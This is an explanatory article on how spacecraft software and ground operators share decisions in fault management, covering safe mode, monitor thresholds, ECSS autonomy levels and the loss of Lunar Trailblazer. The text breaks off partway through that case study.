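# Onboard autonomy and fault management in spacecraft: what software decides and what ground operators decide

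## How spacecraft are commanded, and what autonomy means

Spacecraft autonomy is a spacecraft's ability to manage its own operations, in normal conditions or after a fault, without help from the ground. Every robotic spacecraft has some autonomy. A simple satellite keeps its batteries charged and its equipment warm when nobody is monitoring it, and a probe at Saturn has to handle certain faults before news of them could reach Earth. Ground operators still make most of the large decisions, such as where the spacecraft goes, what it observes, and how it returns to work after a fault. Each mission's designers choose which decisions to give to onboard software and which to leave to operators, and distance from Earth limits their choice more than anything else.

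### Signal delay and contact windows

Radio signals travel at the speed of light, so an operator who sends a command cannot see its effect until the signal has reached the spacecraft and the reply has come back.

| Spacecraft at | One-way delay | Command and reply |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 44 minutes |
| Jupiter | about 35 to 52 minutes | about 70 to 104 minutes |
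| Neptune | 4 hours 10 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Voyager 1 (November 2026) | 24 hours | 48 hours |

The one-way delays for the Moon, Mars, Neptune and Voyager 1 come from NASA's *What Is a Light-Day?*. Jupiter's delays follow from its distance from the Earth, which varies between about 4.2 and 6.2 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Light takes 8 minutes 20 seconds to travel from the Sun to the Earth.

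Voyager 1, launched in 1977, reached a distance of one light-day, 25.9 billion kilometres, on 18 November 2026. Four days earlier, its operators had noticed that it was no longer sending science or engineering data (NASA, *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day*, 2026). Its radio signal still arrived, but with nothing encoded in it. Engineers must now wait two days for the spacecraft's response to anything they send. "We can't do anything fast," the project manager, Suzanne Dodd, told Foust (*Light-day journey*, 2026).

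Spacecraft also spend long periods out of contact with the ground, even when they are close to Earth. A satellite in low Earth orbit stays above a given ground station's horizon for roughly ten minutes at a time. Deep-space missions share the large antennas of NASA's Deep Space Network, in California, Spain and Australia, and must book time on them. When a spacecraft orbits another planet, the planet can block the signal for part of every orbit. Around solar conjunction, when the Sun lies almost directly between the Earth and the spacecraft, interference can prevent reliable commanding for days or weeks.

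Designers specify how long a spacecraft must be able to handle such gaps. The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), a joint effort of the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry, writes the engineering standards that European missions adapt to their needs. Its *Space segment operability* (ECSS-E-ST-70-11C, revised October 2025) requires a spacecraft to continue normal operations without contact for a period that each mission sets. For deep space, the typical period is ten days plus the longest conjunction. ECSS recommends that a deep-space craft also be able to survive at least that long in safe mode, a simple protected state in which it waits for ground operators.

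During contact, several kinds of specialist work with the spacecraft. Flight controllers send commands and watch the telemetry, the measurements the spacecraft transmits about its own condition. Navigators use tracking measurements to estimate its position and velocity (orbit determination) and calculate the manoeuvres that correct its path. Subsystem engineers each look after one part of the spacecraft, such as power, propulsion or the computers. After a fault, their work is slow and manual. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* describes teams at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs many of NASA's planetary missions, comparing hundreds of telemetry products with archived records and design documents. For a spacecraft at the Moon or Mars, this work can easily take longer than the signal takes to travel.

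### Four ways to command a spacecraft

To photograph a crater, a spacecraft orbiting the Moon must turn until its camera faces the ground, switch the camera on, take the picture, store it and turn back.

A controller could command all of this in real time, checking that each step has worked before starting the next. She sends the turn command, watches the telemetry until the spacecraft has settled, switches on the camera, checks its temperature and sends the command to expose. Each exchange takes a few seconds at the Moon but could take 44 minutes at Mars, where the orbiter would be far past the crater before she knew that the turn had worked. ECSS grades the execution of normal operations in four levels, and real-time control is the lowest, E1. The only stored commands at this level are for safety, such as one that switches the camera off at a fixed time in case the link drops.

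The usual alternative is a command sequence, a list of commands that the ground team prepares in advance and the spacecraft stores. Navigators predict when the orbiter will be over the crater. Planners then set a time for each step, perhaps 14:02 for the turn and 14:07:30 for the exposure, and controllers send the list hours or days ahead. An onboard scheduler releases each command when the clock reaches its time. This is level E2, and it works at any distance, but the commands run whether or not the situation still suits them. A low lunar orbiter covers about 1.6 kilometres a second, so a prediction that is ten seconds wrong puts the camera 16 kilometres from its target. For a similar reason, ECSS forbids the scheduler to release overdue commands after an interruption, because a late exposure would show the wrong ground. Sequences can also contain human mistakes. Morgan's examples are a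 command that accidentally turns off a radio receiver and commands that together turn on more equipment than the power supply can support.

At level E3, the ground sends rules that tell the software what to do when certain events occur. One rule might tell it to take an image once the pointing error is below a tenth of a degree and the crater is in view. Another might cancel the image and file a report if the camera is too hot. ECSS also places onboard control procedures at this level. These are small programs that the ground loads and controls, and they can read any engineering measurement and issue any command that the ground could. The spacecraft can now adapt to a late arrival or a warm camera, but engineers have to work out how triggered actions might conflict with scheduled commands. For example, a rule can start turning the spacecraft when the sequence requires it to hold still.

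The last way is to send a goal, such as an image of a particular crater, taken before Friday with the Sun low and without draining the battery below a given level. Onboard planning software works out the steps and their times, and makes a new plan if the first attempt fails. ECSS calls this goal-oriented re-planning and ranks it highest, at E4. The ground team gives up the chance it has under the other three methods to inspect the commands, or at least the rules, before the spacecraft acts on them.

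One spacecraft can use several of these methods in the same hour. An orbiter may take pictures on a timed sequence while event rules protect its battery and a controller adjusts the radio in real time. The levels therefore apply better to individual functions than to whole spacecraft.

### Faults, failures and anomalies

A fault is a defect or wrong condition in hardware, software or data that can lead to a failure. A failure is the loss of a function that the spacecraft should perform. An anomaly is any behaviour that differs from what engineers expected, whether or not a fault caused it.

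Voyager 1 shows why it is useful to distinguish between an anomaly, a failure and a fault. The empty radio signal was an anomaly as soon as operators noticed it. It was also a failure, because the spacecraft should return data and did not. *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the fault was still unknown on 27 November. After a similar loss of data in November 2023, engineers traced the problem to an onboard computer and restored normal science operations by June 2024. An anomaly can also occur without a fault, as when radiation from a solar flare briefly blinds a healthy star tracker, the sensor that determines a spacecraft's orientation from the stars.

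Definitions of a fault vary a little between organisations. NASA's draft *Fault Management Handbook* (2012), which the agency had not approved, defines a fault as a cause that explains a failure, so a defect becomes a fault only once something has failed. A broader definition also covers a part that was damaged by static electricity in the factory but has worked so far. This is useful to engineers who look for such damage early.

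Fault management is the whole engineering effort, on board and on the ground, to prevent, detect, diagnose and respond to faults. Fault protection is the onboard part, which detects faults and responds without waiting for the ground. Sources also use these terms loosely. NASA's handbook lists "fault protection" among the older names for the entire discipline, and Morgan assigns fault protection to both ground teams and spacecraft. The narrow sense is more useful when discussing whether the spacecraft or the ground acts.

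When a fault occurs, onboard software can aim either to keep the spacecraft safe or to continue the mission. ECSS (2008), since replaced by the current standard, labelled these aims F1 and F2. Suppose the orbiter's star tracker fails an hour before the orbiter reaches the crater. At level F1, the software isolates the failed tracker, reports the problem, puts the spacecraft into a safe state and waits, so the orbiter passes the crater without taking the image. At level F2, the software goes on to select the backup tracker, restore the normal configuration and take the image. Engineers call an F2 design fail-operational.

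The 2025 revision replaces F1 and F2 with detailed requirements for what ECSS calls failure detection, isolation and recovery. Software should handle each failure at the lowest level that can, for instance by repeating a message lost on a data bus, and should pass upward whatever it cannot handle. The ground is the highest level, and the standard also leaves the exit from safe mode to the ground. The older labels are still a useful shorthand, but a single grade never fitted most spacecraft well, because a design may recover fully from some faults and enter safe mode after others.

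### Automation, autonomy and authority

Automation means following fixed steps, while autonomy, in the stricter sense, means making choices that ground operators have left to the software. A timed sequence is automation however long it runs, but a planner that decides to photograph a crater on Thursday instead of Wednesday is autonomous. ECSS instead defines onboard autonomy as the capability to manage operations without ground intervention for a given period. By that definition, a spacecraft that works through ten days of stored commands is autonomous even though it makes no choices.

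Event rules fall between automation and autonomy. Software that skips an image because the camera is hot has selected one action over another, but an engineer wrote both branches and could test both. Bajwa's *Leverage Points for Systems Health Management of Autonomous Systems* treats the distinction as a matter of degree, with a scale for space missions from 0 to 10. A spacecraft that never departs from its preloaded plan scores 1, for "limited automation". One with scripted responses to failures scores 3, and one that compensates for control failures and plans its own trajectory scores 4. Fleets that coordinate themselves are at the top of the scale.

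Whether missions should move up that scale is disputed. Ono, Selva and colleagues (2026), in *Planetary Exploration 3.0*, argue for spacecraft that can change their own functions through software, so that a single mission could explore a world nobody has visited. Such a spacecraft would have so many possible states that ground teams could not make full use of it by command, given long delays, limited data rates and interrupted contact. But having so many states also makes the software's choices harder to test before launch. ECSS leans towards predictability, at least for faults. It requires any onboard response to leave behind a deterministic configuration, meaning one that engineers can predict beforehand.

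Authority is the right to make a decision take effect, as distinct from the ability to compute it, and Bajwa also separates authority from autonomy. Many spacecraft, for example, turn by speeding up or slowing down heavy reaction wheels. Sunlight and other small forces gradually push the wheels towards their top speed, and thrusters then have to fire so that the wheels can slow down, which engineers call offloading. ECSS requires software that can calculate and carry out offloading by itself, but only "if authorised by ground". Controllers can switch the function off without changing what the software is capable of, and can command offloading themselves at a time when it will not spoil an observation. ECSS requires such a switch for every autonomous function.

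### Four tests for placing a decision

Four questions help determine whether software or ground operators should make a decision: how soon it is needed, which of them has the necessary information, whether the action is reversible, and who else it affects.

Urgency is the easiest to put in numbers. Let *T* be the time between the first detectable sign of trouble and harm that nobody can repair; NASA's handbook has a closely related quantity, time to criticality. The ground can take the decision only if

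*T* > *w* + 2*d* + *h*

where *w* is the time lost waiting for contact, *d* is the one-way signal delay, and *h* is the time people need to understand the data, agree on an action and prepare the commands. For a satellite in low Earth orbit *d* is a few thousandths of a second, and *w* may be an hour or more. For Voyager 1 the term 2*d* alone is two days. Morgan gives a case from Cassini, the spacecraft that orbited Saturn, in which *T* could be shorter than *d*. If a valve failed to close after the spacecraft had pressurised its fuel tanks, the pressure could reach a catastrophic level before the first warning arrived on Earth, more than an hour later. Ground controllers might hold full authority over that valve and be unable to use it.

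Morgan draws from such cases the general rule that fault protection belongs on board only where a ground response is not feasible or practical, or where the fault must be remedied within a set time. Ground operators handle all other faults, and in every case they diagnose the fault and return the spacecraft to normal operations. Under ECSS, each mission sets a minimum number of hours for the ground to react, with a separate figure for critical phases. The design may not depend on operators reacting faster than that, so any decision needed sooner must be made on board.

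The spacecraft and the ground have different information. The spacecraft has the most recent measurements, many of which are never sent because the radio link can't carry them all. The ground has years of records, the design documents, the specialists and the tracking data. A rover should therefore handle a rock in front of its wheel, which it can see now, while an engineer with six years of data should handle a sensor that has drifted slowly over that time. Sometimes neither side has enough information, as in the first weeks after Voyager 1 stopped sending usable data, when engineers had little to work with beyond the radio signal itself.

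Mistakes do less harm when they can be reversed. ECSS requires that spacecraft be able to switch from main to backup units and back, so software that swaps out a healthy unit by mistake does limited damage. Using propellant or firing an explosive bolt can't be undone. For such actions, the standard requires that no single command, executed at the wrong time or in the wrong configuration, can lose the mission, and it suggests two independent commands, ARM and then FIRE. This guards against human error as much as software error.

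Onboard decisions differ in who else they affect. A wrong exposure setting spoils one picture, while entry into safe mode interrupts the work of every instrument team on the mission. A manoeuvre in a crowded Earth orbit changes the collision risk for other operators' satellites. Those operators may be about to manoeuvre too, and software on one spacecraft may have no way to consult them.

The tests can give conflicting results. When a probe arrives at a planet, its engine must start at a particular minute, which is a reason to rely on software, but the probe will not get a second chance, which is a reason to involve people. Missions commonly split the decision. People settle the plan and test the commands well in advance, and the software then carries them out, with authority to handle faults that cannot wait for a response from the ground.

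## How fault protection detects a problem and makes the spacecraft safe

In most onboard fault protection, software repeatedly compares a measurement with a limit. If the measurement stays beyond the limit for long enough, the software runs a stored set of actions. If those actions don't fix the problem, it tries stronger ones. As a last resort, it puts the whole spacecraft into safe mode and waits for instructions from ground operators.

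Suppose a thruster valve on a lunar orbiter sticks open while the orbiter is behind the Moon. Propellant keeps escaping, and the orbiter begins to spin. The spin could soon turn the solar panels away from the Sun and the antenna away from Earth, and controllers cannot find out about the valve until the orbiter comes back into view.

### Monitors and thresholds

The orbiter's gyroscopes measure how fast it is turning, and once a second a monitor compares that rate with a threshold. If the orbiter never turns faster than 0.2 degrees a second in normal use, engineers might set the threshold at 0.5. Each reading above the threshold adds one to a counter, and a reading below it resets the counter to zero. When the counter reaches a number the engineers chose in advance, the monitor requests a response.

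Engineers call this counter a persistence filter. It mainly stops a momentary false reading from triggering anything, but Morgan says it also gives some equipment time to start up before its readings mean much, and can give a monitor closer to the fault a chance to act first. Deep Impact, the NASA spacecraft that sent a probe into a comet in 2005, used more steps. SAE Mobilus' *Methodology for Designing Fault-Protection Software* (2006) explains that a monitor on that mission first produced a "raw opinion", which had to pass logic and timing checks before it could lead to an alarm and a response.

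*Fault Protection* (1995), a set of design rules from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), recommends direct measurements over calculated ones. It allows a response only when performance is unacceptable or there is a significant risk to the mission or a subsystem. It also recommends that telemetry include each monitor's "high water mark", the closest it has come to tripping, so that engineers can spot a threshold that is too tight before it causes a false alarm.

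A threshold that suits one phase of a flight can be wrong for another. When Voyager 2 launched on 20 August 1977, its rocket turned and shook it more than the attitude-control software allowed for, because engineers had set that software up for quiet flight in deep space. The software treated the motion as a sign of faulty equipment and switched to backup units, although the original ones were healthy. Under JPL's 1995 rules, ground operators, a stored sequence or a fault response can change a threshold. A sequence can therefore raise the threshold before a rough manoeuvre and lower it afterwards.

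### How many readings to wait for

Let *p* be the probability that a reading is falsely above the threshold, *N* the number of readings in a day, and *k* the number of consecutive high readings that the monitor requires. If the errors are independent, meaning that one false reading doesn't make the next more likely, the expected number of false alarms in a day is about

*N* × *p*ᵏ

With one reading a second, *N* is 86,400. If one reading in a thousand is false, the results are as follows.

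| Consecutive readings required | False alarms | Extra delay before a response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 a day | none |
| 2 | one in 12 days | 1 second |
| 3 | one in 32 years | 2 seconds |
| 4 | one in 32,000 years | 3 seconds |

The orbiter can easily tolerate two more seconds of slow spin. Electrical faults may leave less time to respond, because a computer that loses power can lose the contents of its memory. NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter once rebooted its computer and entered safe mode while it was behind Mars. According to JPL's *Orbiter Puts Itself Into Precautionary Mode*, one possible cause was a cosmic ray that produced a false voltage reading for 9 microseconds, long enough to trigger the reboot. A longer filter would have screened out such a reading but also delayed the response to a real loss of power.

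Each additional monitor makes a false alarm more likely. *A State Machine Architecture for Aerospace Vehicle Fault Protection* (Schulte, 2018) counts more than 250 monitors on Dawn, which orbited the asteroid Vesta and the dwarf planet Ceres. If 250 monitors each took one reading a second, with the same error rate and a three-reading filter, the spacecraft would have a false alarm about every 46 days. Requiring a fourth reading would reduce that to one every 127 years.

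Longer filters can also miss real faults. A loose connector that cuts a heater's power for two seconds at a time never produces three bad readings in a row, however often the power drops.

### Stuck sensors and cross-checks

The figure of 32 years holds only if the errors are independent, and sensor errors often come in groups. If one reading in a thousand is still false, but each false reading has an even chance of being followed by another, the 86 false readings in a day form about 43 runs. A quarter of those runs last three readings or more, so the three-reading monitor raises about 11 false alarms a day.

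Requiring more consecutive bad readings before the monitor trips does not help when a sensor is stuck, because every later reading is false. If a gyroscope sticks at 0.8 degrees a second, the monitor trips on the third reading, and requiring a hundred would only delay the false alarm by 97 seconds. If the gyroscope sticks at zero, the monitor will never detect a real spin, however many readings it requires.

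Software needs other evidence to catch such errors. It can test whether a reading is physically possible. If a leaking thruster can increase the spin rate by no more than 0.05 degrees per second each second, a jump from 0 to 0.8 degrees per second between two readings must come from the sensor. A second gyroscope provides a stronger check. If one gyroscope is stuck high, a monitor that requires both to agree raises a false alarm only when the healthy one also gives three false readings in a row, which brings the rate back to one false alarm in 32 years.

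JPL's rules require detections from independent sources wherever a sensor error could trigger a severe response, such as an irreversible hardware swap or heavy use of propellant. The second source may be another sensor of the same type or a different way to measure the same thing. A different method is safer in one respect, because identical sensors, such as two gyroscopes, may share a design flaw. Software can instead check a gyroscope against a star tracker by calculating the spacecraft's rate of turn from the apparent movement of the stars.

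If fault protection responds only when two gyroscopes agree, a backup stuck at zero would block the response to a real spin. When two sensors disagree, software may be unable to tell which is wrong, but with three it can accept the majority reading.

### Escalation and its limits

When the valve is stuck open, the gyroscopes are correct and the third high reading starts a response. JPL's rules call for the mildest action first, then progressively stronger ones. Schulte describes five levels, which would apply to the valve roughly as follows.

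| Level | Where the trouble lies | Usual onboard action | Example: the stuck valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Inside one unit | The unit repeats a command or restarts | The valve's electronics repeat the command to close |
| 1 | A unit fails or its subsystem works less well | Subsystem software restarts the unit or switches to a backup | Attitude-control software shuts off that set of thrusters and uses the backup set |
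| 2 | The subsystem has not recovered | System software switches to a redundant set of equipment | The backup electronics take over all the valves |
| 3 | Equipment that runs fault protection fails | The spacecraft switches to its redundant side | The backup computer takes over |
| 4 | Several serious failures, or one that affects the whole system | Safe mode | The orbiter stops its work and waits for the ground |

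Morgan explains that on JPL spacecraft, a subsystem handles a fault itself if it can recover without disturbing any other subsystem, and software on the main computer handles all other faults.

While the response runs, other monitors may trip. The spin turns the solar panels away from the Sun, so the battery voltage drops, and the radio signal weakens as the antenna swings away from the Earth. Treating these as three separate faults could start three responses that interfere with each other. JPL's designers therefore assume that only one fault occurs at a time, and that anything else the monitors detect during a response is a symptom of that fault. This assumption makes the software's behaviour easier to predict, but a second, unrelated fault in the same few minutes may not get the response it needs.

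Responses must also stop at some point. If a stuck gyroscope indicates a spin that does not exist, switching to the other set of thrusters will not change the reading, and the software could switch between the two sets forever. To prevent such loops, JPL's fault responses disable themselves after their final action. The 1995 rules also require that a response to a false alarm not endanger the spacecraft, although this is only a goal during critical events.

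### Watchdog and command-loss timers

Monitors can't run if the computer stops working, so a watchdog timer detects that failure. The timer is a countdown, usually in separate hardware, that working software restarts at short intervals. If the software freezes, the countdown reaches zero and the hardware resets the computer or switches control to a backup. A watchdog can't detect software that keeps running but calculates the wrong answer, because that software still restarts the countdown.

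A command-loss timer applies the same method to the radio link, over days instead of seconds. Each command from Earth resets the timer to its starting value, usually several days. If the timer reaches zero, the software responds as if the spacecraft can no longer receive commands. The cause could be a broken receiver, an antenna pointing the wrong way, a mistaken command that turned the radio off, or a fault at the ground station. The software cannot identify the cause, so it tries one remedy after another.

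Morgan describes how the software on Cassini, the Saturn orbiter, tried to restore contact with controllers. It first entered safe mode, pointed the main antenna at the Sun and waited 15 hours. This also pointed the antenna roughly towards Earth, which never appears more than about six degrees from the Sun when seen from Saturn. The software then swapped radio units in groups, pausing for five to seven hours after each group so that controllers could try to reach the spacecraft. After trying every group, it switched to the backup main computer and began again. Any command that got through stopped the process and left the spacecraft in the configuration that had worked.

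Unlike other fault responses, this one does not disable itself but keeps trying, because a spacecraft that cannot receive commands has no other way to get help.

Setting the timer too short can start needless hardware swaps after a few missed contacts, while setting it too long leaves a spacecraft with a dead receiver idle for days. Operators can change the setting in flight. *E16A Safing Recovery Overview Part 2* (Allbaugh, 1998) charts the Jupiter orbiter Galileo's recovery from safe mode and includes a step labelled "CMDLOSS to 9 days", apparently a new value for this timer.

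### What safe mode does and leaves undone

When a typical spacecraft enters safe mode, it stops its command sequence and turns off its instruments and other non-essential equipment. It rotates to an attitude that keeps its temperature safe and switches to a low-gain antenna, which covers a wide angle but carries little data.

Sometimes hardware has to act before safe mode can start. Cassini drew its electricity from three radioisotope generators, and a short circuit in one could have cut power to the main computer, which ran the safe-mode software. The power subsystem therefore acted first. It isolated all three generators, cut off non-essential equipment, restored the voltage and turned the essential units back on, including the computer. The computer then checked each generator, reconnected the healthy ones and put the spacecraft into safe mode.

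The best direction for a spacecraft to point depends on its mission. A spacecraft with solar panels usually has to face them towards the Sun or its battery will run down, as happened to NASA's small lunar orbiter Lunar Trailblazer in 2025. Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere, must keep its heat shield towards the Sun. It has no contact with the ground during many of its passes, so its onboard software is designed to correct pointing errors and computer glitches without help (Kubota and Smith, 2024).

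When the needs of safe mode conflict, JPL's rules put the safety of the hardware first, the ability to receive commands second and the ability to transmit third. Receiving ranks above transmitting because engineers can still try to repair a spacecraft that can receive commands but not transmit. The spacecraft should be able to stay in safe mode for at least two weeks.

Safe mode interrupts science, whatever the cause. Juno, a NASA spacecraft in orbit around Jupiter, entered safe mode in April 2025 about an hour before its 71st close pass of the planet, and again 45 minutes after the pass. JPL's *NASA's Juno Back to Normal Operations After Entering Safe Mode* reports that the spacecraft behaved as its designers intended. It rebooted its computer, turned off non-essential functions and pointed its antenna at the Earth. Its instruments stayed off for the rest of the flyby. Designers often suspend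 safe mode during events that cannot wait, such as orbit insertion.

After a spacecraft enters safe mode, engineers on the ground still have to find out what went wrong, which can take a long time. By early September 2009, the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter had entered safe mode four times that year. After the earlier events, engineers had programmed it to save engineering data often, in memory that would survive a reboot, so that the next event would leave a better record (JPL, *Mars Orbiter Puts Itself in Safe Mode Again*, 2009). After the fourth, they kept science on hold while they looked for the cause. They found a weakness that a further event could have exposed and began to develop extra protection against it (JPL, *Preventive Care Continues; Science on Hold*, 2009).

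### How often safe mode happens

Imken and colleagues at JPL made the first statistical study of safe mode on interplanetary spacecraft. *Missed Thrust Events in Deep Space Trajectories* (Gereshes, 2019) dates the study to 2018. They collected 240 events from 21 spacecraft, starting with Galileo, launched in 1989. In *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (2019), Pujari, Imken and Lightsey fitted curves to the same data. Their basic model gives an 80% chance that the next safe mode comes within 400 days of the last, and a 71.5% chance that recovery takes at most 72 hours.

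The model is a Weibull distribution, which engineers often use for the time until something fails. The probability that the event has happened by time *t* is

*F*(*t*) = 1 − exp[−(*t*/*θ*)^*β*]

where *θ* sets the time scale and *β* sets whether the event becomes more or less likely as time passes. For the time between safe modes, *θ* is about 228 days and *β* is 0.87. For recovery, *θ* is about 59 hours and *β* is 1.14. These values imply a median of about 149 days between events and 43 hours for recovery. The corresponding averages are 245 days and 56 hours, so a typical spacecraft spends about 1% of its time recovering from safe mode. The total interruption is longer, because it includes the wait for a scheduled contact to reveal the problem.

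Pujari (2018), in *A Statistical Analysis and Predictive Modeling of Safing Events for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, points out that a value of *β* below 1 means the daily risk of a safing event falls as time passes since the last one. A combination of two Weibull curves fits recovery times better than a single curve. In the combined model, about 5% of recoveries form a separate group that takes around nine days, so a mission that plans only for the average recovery time will sometimes be badly short of time.

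These figures are more useful for early planning than for making predictions about a particular spacecraft. The analysis treats all 21 spacecraft as one population and every event as independent, and it leaves out safe modes that trigger others. The Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter had four events in 2009, which shows that they can occur in clusters.

Recovery time matters most for spacecraft with electric engines, which produce little thrust and may have to run for weeks or months. Sinha and Beeson (2025), in *Initial Guess Generation for Low-Thrust Trajectory Design with Robustness to Missed-Thrust-Events*, simulated a flight to lunar orbit that needed 2,038 kilograms of propellant. A 60-hour interruption at the first engine burn raised that by 8 kilograms. They warn that an interruption at other points, such as just before a flyby, may make the route impossible to recover.

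### Rules, state machines and models

A monitor and its response together form a rule such as "if this measurement is wrong for this long, do that". The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which builds spacecraft for NASA, began using explicit rules, separate from the main flight software, with the Advanced Composition Explorer (ACE), a solar observatory launched in 1997. Before that, APL's engineers wrote any autonomous behaviour directly into the main flight software. Separate rules let them finish that software before they had decided on every fault response, and on later missions they could change the rules in flight.

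The number of rules then grew from 64 on ACE to 259 on CONTOUR, a comet mission launched in 2002, according to Cancro's *APL Spacecraft Autonomy* (2010). MESSENGER, which went to Mercury, had only 208, but each was far more complicated. The average rule contained 10.2 values, up from 2.4 on CONTOUR, so the total number of values rose from about 620 to about 2,120. Schulte prints one APL rule that makes eight comparisons. They cover the mission phase, the voltage and status of a radio amplifier, and two battery pressure sensors, each with a test of whether its reading is valid.

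Rules can also switch other rules on and off, so engineers cannot judge one rule without knowing which others are active. Testing each requirement on the autonomy system for STEREO, a pair of solar observatories launched in 2006, took about 14 staff hours. Dawn's engineers kept its monitors and more than 250 response sequences in a spreadsheet. They had to use a model checker, a program that searches a system's possible states for violations of its requirements, to confirm the logic was sound.

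Some engineers see a deeper problem in the thresholds themselves. One, quoted by Schulte, asks whether a tripped threshold means that a device has failed, that it cannot do its job, or that designers have decided something must be done. The engineer says conventional designs reduce all of these to "an inscrutable act of arithmetic". Tripped thresholds are especially hard to interpret in guidance, navigation and control. Rasmussen notes in *GN&C Fault Protection Fundamentals* (2008) that these systems face a complex mix of problems even in normal conditions.

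A state machine makes the interpretation explicit by listing the conditions a device can be in and the events that move it from one to another. *State Machine Fault Protection for Autonomous Proximity Operations* (Schulte and Spencer, 2017) uses the example of a camera's power switch. The switch is normally open or closed, and commands move it between the two. Too much current can trip it open, and it can also fail permanently in either position. If the camera has no power, a simple rule might activate a backup camera. A state machine would first check whether the last command had opened the switch, in which case nothing is wrong, or whether an overload had tripped it, in which case a reset might be enough. Old or false readings can still put the state machine in the wrong state.

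APL compared rule-based and state-machine fault protection, using Solar Probe Plus (later renamed Parker Solar Probe) as the test case. Schulte reports that both APL's rule-based system and its state-machine system, ExecSpec, could express all the fault protection the mission needed. The comparison favoured state machines because their diagrams are easier to review and they handle interdependent subsystems better. APL still chose the rule-based system because it had a long record in flight.

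That choice is defensible because both systems could express the same behaviour. State machines mainly helped engineers find mistakes, and APL already had experience of finding mistakes in rules. Better tools could strengthen the case for state machines. In early trials, a model checker tested STEREO requirements on an ExecSpec model at up to one requirement per second. Cancro cautions that the method fails on very large models, can't find errors in anything the model omits, and does not replace tests on real hardware. State machines have also flown on Deep Space 1 and Deep Impact, whose engineers generated fault-protection code automatically from models.

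Engineers also use "model-based" for work done entirely on the ground. HelioSwarm, a planned NASA mission, will study the solar wind with one hub spacecraft and eight small satellites. NASA's *Integrating Model-Based Systems Engineering and Fault Management to Enable Autonomous Space Missions*, updated in August 2026, describes how the company Qualtech Systems built a model of the mission's early design and converted it into a model of how parts could fail. From the failure model, Qualtech's software generated tables of possible failures and their effects, along with fault trees, which trace a failure back to its possible causes. The software also recommended where to put sensors.

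Teams often add fault management only after designing the normal system, when it is harder to add a missing sensor. By modeling failures earlier, they can discover that the planned sensors could not distinguish a stuck valve from a faulty gyroscope, early enough to add one that could. Engineers still have to choose the thresholds, filters and responses that will run on board.

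## When fault protection causes or worsens a failure

Fault protection can endanger a spacecraft when a threshold, a stored setting or a response is wrong. NASA lost Mars Global Surveyor in 2006 and Lunar Trailblazer in 2025, and Japan lost the X-ray satellite Hitomi in 2016, after onboard responses made smaller errors fatal. In each case, people on the ground had missed a chance to catch an error.

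| Spacecraft | First fault | Harmful automatic response | Missed human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Trailblazer | A voltage limit set too low, and a sign error in the pointing of the solar arrays | Repeated resets that restored the wrong pointing | No test of the arrays with the final flight software |
| Mars Global Surveyor | Data written to the wrong memory addresses | A turn that exposed a battery to the Sun | No review that caught the wrong addresses |
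| Hitomi | A false estimate of the satellite's rotation | Thruster firings that sped up the spin | No simulation of the new thruster settings |

### Lunar Trailblazer's first night

Lunar Trailblazer was a small NASA orbiter intended to map water on the Moon. It was a Class D mission, meaning NASA accepted more risk in return for a lower cost. Caltech led and operated the mission, JPL managed the project, and Lockheed Martin built the spacecraft. The orbiter launched on 26 February 2025 and first made contact at 8:13 that evening, US Eastern time, according to JPL's *NASA's Lunar Trailblazer Moon Mission Ends* (2025). Operators had lost contact by the next morning. NASA's *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (2025) lists 15 events that led to the loss. NASA released the report only after a freedom of information request, and NPR's *NASA lost a lunar spacecraft one day after launch*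 (2026) made its findings public.

In the first event, a monitor for overvoltage, which can damage electronics, tripped falsely four times because its limit was too low. A power specialist had corrected the limit on paper before launch, but nobody carried the correction into the final fault protection documents or the software. A persistence filter gives little protection against such a mistake, because the readings are accurate and only the limit is wrong.

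Next, the power supply apparently reset itself. The radio signal vanished for about 12 minutes and the main computer rebooted. NASA's board traced the resets to another part of fault protection, the response to communication errors between the computer and the power supply. During testing, engineers had seen many errors on a data link, with a different result after each reset. Because the remedy was in the flight software, Lockheed Martin treated these errors as faults for the onboard responses to handle.

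Operators then discovered that the solar arrays were facing away from the Sun. The stored calculation that safe mode used to point them contained a sign error. Engineers had defined each array's axis of rotation as pointing out of the spacecraft instead of into it, which reversed the direction of a positive turn. An array that should turn 90 degrees one way but turns 90 degrees the other way ends up 180 degrees off, which matches the size of the error NPR reported.

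The operators corrected the pointing but not the copy in non-volatile memory, which survives a reset. Every later reset therefore turned the arrays away from the Sun again.

The response to the second false overvoltage alarm was supposed to stop the safe-mode sequence, but it used an abort command that did not work with the flight software. Both sequences kept running and sent conflicting commands to the arrays, and the computer rebooted a second time.

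At about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time, 11 hours after first contact, the power supply opened all its switches and turned the radio off. When the radio came back on, the software's record of the radio's settings no longer matched the actual settings. For four hours, operators could detect the radio's carrier, the plain signal that normally has data encoded in it, but could not receive telemetry or send commands. They had commands ready to turn the arrays towards the Sun and files to correct both safe mode and the voltage limit. The radio came up correctly on its third restart, but the battery ran out within five minutes.

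### Two authorities over one spacecraft

The board concluded that the safing design "employed two parallel authorities rather than single authority". It did not name the two, but safe mode and the overvoltage response fit the description, because each could command the arrays and the overvoltage response could not reliably stop safe mode. Some of the fault protection was in a commercial software package and some in stored sequences. Lockheed Martin had not examined what would happen when several sequences ran at once.

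Under a single authority, one program receives every request and chooses which response runs. The overvoltage monitor could still have requested an array movement, but the program would have finished or cancelled safe mode's movement before allowing the new one. JPL's practice of treating later alarms as symptoms of the first fault has a similar effect.

More than one unit can be responsible for making a spacecraft safe if the units act in a fixed order. On Cassini, the power subsystem restored the voltage before the main computer started safe mode. Lunar Trailblazer had no working sequence of this kind. McDonald and Lightsey's *Fault Management in Small Satellites* recommends explicit rules for how faults interact and a simpler set of operating modes. Having fewer modes reduces the number of combinations engineers have to check.

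### What Lunar Trailblazer's ground teams missed

An end-to-end test starts with the input the software will receive in flight and ends with the physical result. For the arrays, this would have meant having the final safe-mode software command a movement while engineers watched which way the panels turned. The project listed such a test as mandatory, but Lockheed Martin never ran it with the final flight software and operations files.

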